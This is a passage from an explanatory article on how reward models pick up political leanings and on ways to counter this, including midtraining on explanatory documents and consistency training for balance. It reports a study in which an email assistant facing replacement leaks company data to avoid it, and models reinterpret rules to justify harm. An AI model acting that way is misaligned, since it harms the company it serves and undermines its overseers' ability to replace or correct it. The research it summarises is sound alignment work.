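where h₁ and h₂ are their internal states. It therefore helps only if the political difference between the answers lies mostly along p. There is some reason for optimism, since Xia, Tang and Li found one direction that roughly ordered tweets by their politics. Removing such a direction would also work whether the leaning came from the annotators or from the base model.

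But a left–right direction can't describe people like the Shakers, whose views don't all fall on one side. The direction may also overlap with something useful, as agreement does. If a model represents accurate statements about climate change as left-leaning, removing the political direction will make it worse at rewarding accuracy. Developers could test for both problems by finding p from opposing statements on some subjects and then removing it. They would check whether the score gaps narrow on other subjects and whether the model still recognizes factual errors.

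Telling the reward model whose views to use takes far fewer resources. Elle tried three kinds of prompt: a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question about the person with the answer filled in. None reliably brought a model's scores closer to the chosen group's opinions, and most models matched the group better without the prompt. On a test of stereotypes, the prompts made two reward models more likely to favor stereotyped text and one less likely.

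These were mostly models from 2023, and nobody had trained them to follow such descriptions. A prompt may still work if the developer trains the model to use such context, as Pitis and colleagues did. Developers can instead build a separate reward model for each person or group.

### Explaining the choices

The same choices often fit several explanations, and developers can try to influence which one a model learns. In their work on model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues wrote two sets of principles that both explained the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set based them on a preference for affordable things, and the other on a preference for American things. The experiment then had three stages:

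1. Two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on documents discussing the principles, with each copy reading about only one set.
2. Both copies trained on identical examples of the cheese preferences.
3. The researchers asked both about subjects that the cheese examples never mentioned.

The copy given documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The copy given documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but not trained on the cheese examples showed these values less strongly, so the cheese examples also contributed. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

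The rule that updated the odds in the recipe example shows why this can work:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(examples | affordability) / P(examples | America)

If both explanations predict the cheese choices equally well, the fraction equals 1, and whichever explanation was more likely before the examples is still more likely after them. The documents change how likely each explanation is before the examples.

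Li and colleagues also applied the method to a safety problem. In their test, an assistant that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking company data. Training on documents that explain why an AI shouldn't protect itself this way, and then on sample conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither kind of training alone came close to these results.

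Explaining the reasons behind rules helped more than giving the rules alone. Models trained only on rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they explained the values behind the original rules.

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) reported related results for older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own bad behavior on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that some of the benefits of training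 on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Their own experiments show that a few conflicting examples can undo the effect of training on documents first. In an invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about one of the two approaches, then on 8,192 sample decisions that fitted both. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the sample decisions with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter reduced this to 13%.

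Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is fragile, but an ideal reasoner might also change its mind. Suppose someone trying to save money would make each of the 164 choices 90% of the time, and someone following the charter would make it by mistake 10% of the time. Each choice then makes the odds that the person is trying to save money nine times higher, so seven choices outweigh starting odds of a million to one against it.

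The same reasoning suggests that a few direct labels on a subject could override much of what a reward model had extrapolated. It also suggests that enough labels could outweigh what documents tell the model about its annotators. In the earlier recipe example, where all the annotators were of one type, about 690 labels would overcome odds of a million to one against that type. Telling a model that its annotators are probably politically mixed might therefore have no lasting effect if the labels kept giving evidence of one type.

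Documents that explain how the labels arose might have a longer-lasting effect. If the guidelines require annotators to choose formal responses, those choices are not evidence of the annotators' politics, so a model that had learned about the guidelines would not change its estimate of their politics however many such labels it saw. This would work only if the explanation were true and the model used it, and tastes that the guidelines don't cover would still be evidence.

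Other results from Baines and colleagues suggest that a model may not use the explanation. Their sample decisions demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. A model that usually chose the cheapest crew could discuss and endorse the charter as readily as one that followed it. Most of these experiments used one random seed and one invented world, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings.

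All of this work trained assistants on sample answers or with reinforcement learning, not reward models on preference labels. To try it on a reward model, developers would train the base model on the explanatory documents and then on the labels. Li and colleagues normally train on the documents before any chat training, but many reward models start from a model that has already had chat training. Whoever writes the documents would also have a lot of influence over the result, because they would choose which of the possible explanations the model learns.

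### Changing how the scores are used

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and rely on it less for unlabeled subjects, for instance by shrinking the gaps between its scores. The gaps have to shrink drastically to make much difference. In the earlier example, a stereotype gave one immigration answer a lead of 1.39. With a weak drift penalty (β = 0.1), that lead multiplies the odds of the answer by about a million during the assistant's training. Half the lead still multiplies them by about 1,000, and a tenth of it by about 4. The assistant keeps its original leaning only if the scores are equal, because the odds then don't change.

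Shrinking the gaps also gives up useful extrapolation, such as recognizing a new kind of fraud. To keep it, developers need a way to tell which scores to trust less. One option is to train several reward models and reduce the score when they disagree. But models that share a base model and annotators may all make the same inference about politics, and their agreement would make that inference look reliable. Fein and colleagues make the related point that such ensembles make scores more stable in general but can't remove one particular bias. Training each model on a different group of annotators, as in a cohort comparison, would be more informative.

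A developer may instead want the assistant to treat opposing political requests equally, whatever its annotators believe. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked current assistants to argue for and against each topic in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism. One measure scored how evenly an assistant framed the two sides. Another, called helpfulness consistency, is actually the average helpfulness of the answers, which a judge scored separately.

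The researchers needed to measure both balance and helpfulness because an assistant can do well on one and badly on the other. Hedging on every political question looks balanced but is little use, and arguing enthusiastically for whatever the user wants is helpful but often slanted. Instructions alone didn't improve both. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness, balance improved but helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

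Their training method uses reinforcement learning with two kinds of prompt. On one kind, a language model compares the assistant's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The reward is

reward = balance × helpfulness

where balance is highest midway between the examples. A useless answer therefore earns nothing, however balanced it is. On the other kind of prompt, the reward depends only on helpfulness. About 500 prompts of each kind produced these results:

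| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among the other assistants tested. Training also raised Qwen's score on a separate test of even-handedness from 82% to 98% and moved its choices between policies toward the center.

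This method bases the reward on political subjects on a written standard of balance, not on an estimate of what annotators would say. Developers could use it alongside an ordinary reward model, but they would have to list the contested subjects in advance and decide what the two sides are. Phan and colleagues had a language model write the left- and right-leaning examples, and any slant in those examples would shift the midpoint. Their topics come mainly from American politics.

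The midpoint also may not be what the public wants. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who discuss an issue before recommending a policy. They mention earlier work that simulated such an assembly with language models. A simulated assembly would be cheap, but it would depend on the same knowledge of public opinion that leads language models to exaggerate differences between groups.
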